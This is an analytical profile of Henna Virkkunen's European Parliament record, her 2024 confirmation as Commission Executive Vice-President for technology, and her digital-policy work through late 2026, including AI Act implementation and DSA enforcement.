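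| Term | Written questions | On technology | Oral questions | On technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2019 | 40 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| 2019–2024 | 76 | about 15 (includes industry) | 6 | 1 |

The number of written questions Virkkunen asked about technology doubled between her first and second terms, but she also asked nearly twice as many questions overall. Technology's share rose only from about 18% to 20%, and even that could be because the second-term figure includes industry. The figures therefore give little support to Kroet's view that Virkkunen's interest in technology was growing.

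In her first term, Virkkunen asked about subjects such as consumer protection, access to data and VAT on digital books. In her second, six of her written questions concerned copyright and the audiovisual sector. In 2021 she pressed the Commission to ensure that the Digital Services Act did not protect services that profited from pirated films. Such questions can show which subjects a member wanted to raise, but not how much influence she had. Asking one takes little effort, and the idea may come from a voter or a lobbyist.

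EUmatrix's *VIRKKUNEN, Henna* page counted 305 declared meetings with outside interests in the term that began in 2019. This figure also calls for caution, because rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs had to publish such meetings, and a member with many files would therefore have a long list.

In November 2023, while the Commission was considering a Digital Networks Act to overhaul telecoms rules, Virkkunen submitted a question that anticipated her later work on simplification, the Commission's programme of cutting reporting duties and overlaps in EU law. She wrote that "ambitious, quantitative targets must be set to reduce the amount of unnecessary regulation" and that someone should actively monitor progress. She asked whether the Commission would start removing unnecessary rules before its term ended.

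In her DSA opinion she had tried to spare small firms from particular duties, but here she wanted a numerical target for cutting rules across a whole sector, arguing that lighter regulation would encourage investment. A target makes it harder for officials to promise simplification and then do nothing. It can also reward them for cutting rules that cost little to follow, and they still have to work out which rules are unnecessary. Some telecoms rules, for example, exist to let smaller operators use a dominant company's network.

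### Artificial intelligence

Virkkunen's part in AI policy was smaller than some profiles suggest. Parltrack lists her only as a substitute on AIDA, the special committee on artificial intelligence, from September 2020 to March 2022, though Agence Europe's *Finland’s Henna Virkkunen appointed European Commissioner for Technological Sovereignty* calls her a member. AIDA held hearings but could not amend laws. In its final report, which the Parliament adopted in May 2022, it warned that the EU was falling behind in AI and argued that regulation should depend on the risk of each use.

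Virkkunen's name is on 74 amendments to the AI Act, but she was not one of its rapporteurs. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led the work, and another EPP member, Eva Maydell, drafted ITRE's opinion.

On 13 March 2024 the Parliament approved the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2024) lists Virkkunen among those in favour. So were almost all of her group, as HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* shows:

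| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party | 153 | 1 | 4 |
| Social Democrats | 129 | 0 | 1 |
| Renew | 80 | 2 | 7 |
| Greens/EFA | 58 | 6 | 0 |
| The Left | 4 | 21 | 4 |

Voting with such a large majority is weak evidence of what she thought of particular rules. But three of the four EPP members who abstained, Angelika Niebler, Sara Skyttedal and Jörgen Warborn, had each signed hundreds of amendments with her over the years. Breyer voted against because he thought the Act would legitimise facial recognition in public places.

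Virkkunen seems to have said little in public about the risks of AI during these ten years. Her name is on 13 amendments to a resolution on industrial policy for AI and robotics but only two to a resolution on AI ethics, though the difference may reflect ITRE's remit. She had to explain her views on the AI Act more fully in autumn 2024, as commissioner-designate.

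## Nomination, confirmation hearing and first two years in the Commission

Petteri Orpo, Finland's prime minister and the leader of the National Coalition Party, announced at a party rally in Tampere on 15 June 2024 that Virkkunen would be the country's candidate for the Commission, according to Agence Europe's *Finland nominates Henna Virkkunen as candidate for post of European Commissioner* (2024). She had won her third term in the European Parliament six days earlier. The rest of the procedure took five and a half months:

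| Date (2024) | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 June | Orpo announces her name |
| Early July | The Finnish government formally nominates her |
| 17 September | Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, allocates the portfolios |
| October | The legal affairs committee clears her declaration of interests, and she answers Parliament's written questions |
| 12 November | Two committees question her in public |
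| 20 November | The committees' coordinators approve her |
| 27 November | Parliament elects the whole Commission |
| 1 December | She takes office |

Orpo named only one candidate, though he had other options. The outgoing Finnish commissioner, Jutta Urpilainen, was unlikely to be reappointed because she was a Social Democrat and her party now led the opposition. A senior minister such as Foreign Minister Elina Valtonen would have had the standing, but sending her would have meant a reshuffle. Orpo could also have picked one of his party's three newcomers to the European Parliament. He may not have seriously considered any of these alternatives.

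In July von der Leyen asked governments to propose both a man and a woman, unless they were renominating a sitting commissioner. Most ignored the request and proposed only one candidate, usually a man. As a woman and a former minister from von der Leyen's own political family, Virkkunen was therefore well placed for a senior post.

### The portfolio

Von der Leyen set out the job in a mission letter (European Commission, 2024). Virkkunen runs the digital and frontier technologies portfolio herself, with support from two Commission departments, and guides other commissioners' work on security, borders, defence and the rule of law.

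| Area | Her task | Whom she works with |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Give start-ups access to supercomputers within 100 days, write a strategy for using AI in industry and public services, help set up a research council | Research commissioner, on the council |
| Cloud computing | Propose a Cloud and AI Development Act and a single cloud policy for public bodies | Industry commissioner, on public procurement |
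| Chips and telecoms | Follow up the EU's 2023 law on chips, plan for quantum chips, prepare a Digital Networks Act | Member states and industry |
| Online platforms | Enforce the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) | Competition commissioner, on the DMA |
| Democracy | Help prepare the Democracy Shield, a plan against foreign interference and disinformation | Justice commissioner |
| Migration and internal security | Guide the work on borders, asylum and organised crime | Home affairs commissioner |
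| Defence | Guide the work towards a European Defence Union | Defence commissioner and the EU's foreign policy chief |

The DMA, adopted in 2022, stops the largest platforms from using their position to shut out competitors.

"Guide" is weaker than "responsible". Virkkunen cannot give orders to the commissioners for home affairs, justice and defence, who have their own staff and draft their own proposals, and the letter describes all commissioners as equal. She can bring them together and press for a common position.

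Agence Europe compared Virkkunen's role with those of Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton, who had shared digital policy in the previous Commission. Vestager had also run competition policy and Breton industrial policy, and both portfolios went to other commissioners in 2024. Table.Media's *Digital and innovation policy* (2024) said that anyone wanting to understand Virkkunen's responsibilities "needs a large canvas".

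The letter also contains much of what Virkkunen later promised Parliament. Von der Leyen told every commissioner to help cut companies' reporting duties by at least 25%, and by at least 35% for small and medium-sized firms. She asked Virkkunen to assess within a year whether the EU's digital laws suited smaller companies, and to ensure the laws' "timely and predictable" implementation.

### The written answers

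In her written answers to Parliament, Virkkunen repeated the phrase "timely and predictable" when discussing the AI Act. She argued that safety and innovation were compatible because people are more likely to use AI they trust, and noted that only 8% of EU businesses used AI. She also argued that the Act gave companies one set of rules across the EU, with exemptions for research, and provided regulatory sandboxes where they could test products under a regulator's supervision.

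She also warned that companies would need technical standards to turn the Act's general requirements into something engineers could follow, and wrote that there was "no time to lose" in setting them. Those standards later became the main reason for delaying the Act.

On the DSA she named four priorities:

- the protection of minors
- unsafe goods on online marketplaces
- illegal content, including its spread by algorithms
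- the integrity of information during elections

She promised to use all the Commission's enforcement powers and said platforms had to follow EU law "without delaying tactics". She also thought dialogue was useful and had brought quick results in some cases. On cloud computing, she wanted to stay open to foreign providers while allowing for "sovereign" European services for particularly sensitive uses.

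### The hearing

The industry and internal market committees questioned Virkkunen together for just over three hours on the evening of 12 November, a week after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. The verbatim record, the European Parliament's *Confirmation hearing of Henna Virkkunen* (2024), is more reliable than the press reports, which misplaced some of her answers.

She opened by saying that "eighty per cent of our technology comes from outside the EU", but gave no source. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, had used a similar figure in his report on competitiveness that September, but only for digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. To reduce this dependence, she proposed investing in areas such as AI, chips and cloud computing while holding everyone who did business in Europe to European rules.

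She promised to implement the AI Act swiftly "as an enabler for innovation". She defended its design most fully in reply to Pascale Piera of Patriots for Europe, a nationalist group, who feared that the EU's digital plans would lead to mass files on citizens and companies. Virkkunen said that most uses of AI carried no risk and that the EU encouraged people to innovate in those areas. Systems that helped decide who got a job, a place in education or a bank loan had to meet higher standards and pass an assessment before reaching the market. The Act lets providers of many of these systems carry out the assessment themselves. She told Henrik Dahl, a Danish EPP member, that tests of such systems had already revealed discrimination, but that with the Act in place public bodies should adopt AI "without fear".

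Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, asked about a gap in that protection. Member states might use the Act's national security exemption to acquire facial recognition databases built from images scraped from the internet. Virkkunen said the Commission would have to monitor member states closely, but did not say what it could do if they went ahead.

#### Red tape

Piotr Müller of the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) thought the EU had already regulated too much. He asked Virkkunen to guarantee an end to the Commission's "overactivity" in digital law, and asked whether she would keep the precautionary principle, under which regulators may act before they have full proof of harm. He also wanted her to admit that recent laws had hurt Europe's competitiveness.

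She gave him part of what he wanted, saying she took the criticism seriously and would look for overlapping rules and reporting duties to cut. But she said that innovation often needed regulation, because companies making large, long-term investments want to know what the law will allow. She did not propose changing the precautionary principle or promise a halt to new laws. Such a promise would have been difficult because her opening statement had announced several.

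Svenja Hahn, a German member of the liberal Renew group, agreed with the aim of cutting red tape but told Virkkunen she had been "very vague". Hahn asked how she would measure the cuts, which rules would go, and whether she would accept a "one in, two out" rule, under which two old burdens must be removed for each new one.

In response, Virkkunen made her most specific promises of the evening. On her first day she would ask her staff to list every reporting duty in EU digital law, and after a year she would return to Parliament with a "fitness check" of that law. She also proposed a digital business wallet, through which a company could send information to any public authority. Hahn asked again about "one in, two out", and again got no answer. Hahn's question about measurement also remained open, because a list of duties would not show what each one costs or whether it is worth keeping.

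#### American platforms and European infrastructure

Laura Ballarín Cereza, a Spanish Social Democrat, asked Virkkunen to promise to confront the incoming US administration and the large platforms, and "not only call" on them to behave. She wanted new laws against addictive design and better protection for children and for women facing abuse online. Virkkunen promised to be strict about addictive algorithms and to issue guidelines on protecting minors, but did not mention the US administration.

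Hahn raised the same subject more sharply. J. D. Vance, the US vice-president-elect, had suggested that American support for NATO could depend on how the EU treated Elon Musk's platform X. Virkkunen said that the United States was the EU's most important trade partner and a security partner, that the same rules applied to everyone, and that the Commission sometimes had to open formal proceedings when dialogue failed. When Hanna Gedin of the Left asked for a guarantee regardless of American threats, Virkkunen replied that she would fully enforce the DSA and the DMA.

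She was blunter about China. When Sigrid Friis, a Danish liberal, asked whether Chinese equipment belonged in critical infrastructure, Virkkunen said she was "not satisfied at all", because equipment from high-risk suppliers carried the communications of 42% of European 5G users and only 12 member states had imposed restrictions. But she did not say whether she would make the EU's voluntary guidelines on 5G security binding, as Friis had asked.

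Alexandra Geese, a German Green, saw enforcement as only half of the problem. She argued that Europe could not be sovereign while it relied on American infrastructure, and that data held by American cloud companies was not safe even in European data centres, because those companies were subject to American law. Geese asked Virkkunen to make a European digital infrastructure based on open standards the main goal of her term. She also wanted a strategy based on a scientific study within six months, and a way of measuring what public money achieved.

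Virkkunen called open source a European success story and said that the main purpose of her planned cloud law was to help European providers. She ignored the six-month deadline and the request to measure results. When András László of the Patriots later asked what market share European companies should have, she referred him to the EU's existing 2030 targets. It is therefore hard to say what would count as success in reducing the 80% dependence she had begun with.

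#### Free speech

Klara Dostalova, a Czech member of the Patriots, took the opposite approach to the DSA from Ballarín Cereza. She suspected the Commission of using it for censorship, and asked Virkkunen to publish every request to a large platform to suppress a post or an account, with the reasons, in a public register. The demand was practical, and such a register would have helped to settle whether her suspicion was justified.

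Virkkunen answered by citing safeguards already in the law, which require platforms to tell users why they have removed something and give them a way to dispute it. These safeguards protect users against a platform's decisions, but Dostalova had asked about the Commission's influence on the platform, and Virkkunen did not address the register. She also acknowledged that legal content could still pose a "systemic risk", which the largest platforms have to assess and reduce.

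Fernand Kartheiser of the ECR called that category imprecise and asked whether the Commission was becoming a "Ministry of Truth". Virkkunen replied that the DSA was not a content law, since it left national law to define what was illegal and regulated the procedures that platforms used. This is right about illegal content, but it is a weaker answer on legal content, where platforms and the Commission have to judge what counts as a risk to elections or public debate.

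#### The verdict

Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen wants to boost European investment* reported that she made a good impression on her former colleagues and gave mostly clear answers, but avoided detail on contentious matters and "skilfully sidestepped" questions about the United States. The verbatim record largely supports this. She committed several times to enforcing the law, including against American companies, but would not discuss what the Commission would do if Washington retaliated.

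She gave her most concrete answer on enforcement to Christel Schaldemose, who had led Parliament's work on the DSA. Virkkunen said the Commission's DSA team would grow from about 100 people to 200 by the end of 2025, and the AI Office, which oversees parts of the AI Act, from 70 to 130.

### Eight days of waiting

The committees had planned to assess Virkkunen at ten o'clock that evening, but the political groups postponed the decisions on her and the other Executive Vice-Presidents-designate.

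The dispute was about two of the other candidates. The EPP attacked Teresa Ribera, a Spanish Socialist and the outgoing environment minister, over her government's handling of the floods that had killed more than 200 people around Valencia two weeks earlier. The Social Democrats objected to giving a vice-presidency to Raffaele Fitto, from the party of Italy's right-wing prime minister, Giorgia Meloni. Each side could block the other's candidate, so neither wanted to approve anyone until they had agreed on all of them. The EPP, the Social Democrats and Renew reached an agreement on 20 November.

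Committee chairs Budka and Cavazzini (2024) confirmed in a letter that coordinators representing at least two-thirds of the two committees' members who belonged to a political group had approved Virkkunen that day. The four other committees that gave an opinion also found her qualified. Nothing in the letter suggests that her performance caused the delay.

Parliament must vote on the commissioners as a group. On 27 November it elected them by 370 votes to 282, with 36 abstentions, a much narrower margin than five years earlier, when the vote was 461 to 157. The result reflects discontent with the overall deal and is weak evidence of what members thought of Virkkunen.

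### Three pledges in December 2026

The Commission proposed its digital omnibus, two bills amending several digital laws, on 19 November 2025, just within the one-year deadline Virkkunen had set herself. The fitness check was behind schedule, as the Commission only opened a consultation on it that day. One omnibus bill changes the AI Act and the other mainly changes data and privacy law. Parliament gave final approval to the AI bill in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The bill removes overlaps with machinery safety law and bans AI tools that create fake nude images of people.

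Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry found the simplification drive too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes to the AI Act "more cosmetic than real". The Commission defends the omnibus as a clearer path for developing responsible AI, and Virkkunen plans further cuts.

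She has done less well on her promise to apply the AI Act swiftly. The first bans took effect on time in February 2025, but the omnibus postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Supporters say that companies could not prepare properly because technical standards were missing, and that a delay was better than legal uncertainty. But job applicants and borrowers, whose protection she had used to justify the Act, must wait 16 months longer for that protection.

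The Commission has acted against American companies under the DSA. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the law, partly because X's blue checkmarks misled users. The US Justice Department backed X's court challenge in September 2026, and a department official accused the Commission of exceeding its jurisdiction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US clashes with EU over $136 million fine*. In *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, Cook and Chan (2026) reported a Commission spokesman's reply that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws protecting its citizens.

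Meta avoided a fine in November 2026 by promising to make illegal posts easier to report, according to CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026). Virkkunen said users would no longer need up to 20 clicks to do so. Such a settlement can help users sooner than a fine that a company fights in court, but it spares the company a penalty. Days later, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). That finding came more than two and a half years after the investigation opened, and Meta can still contest it before any fine.
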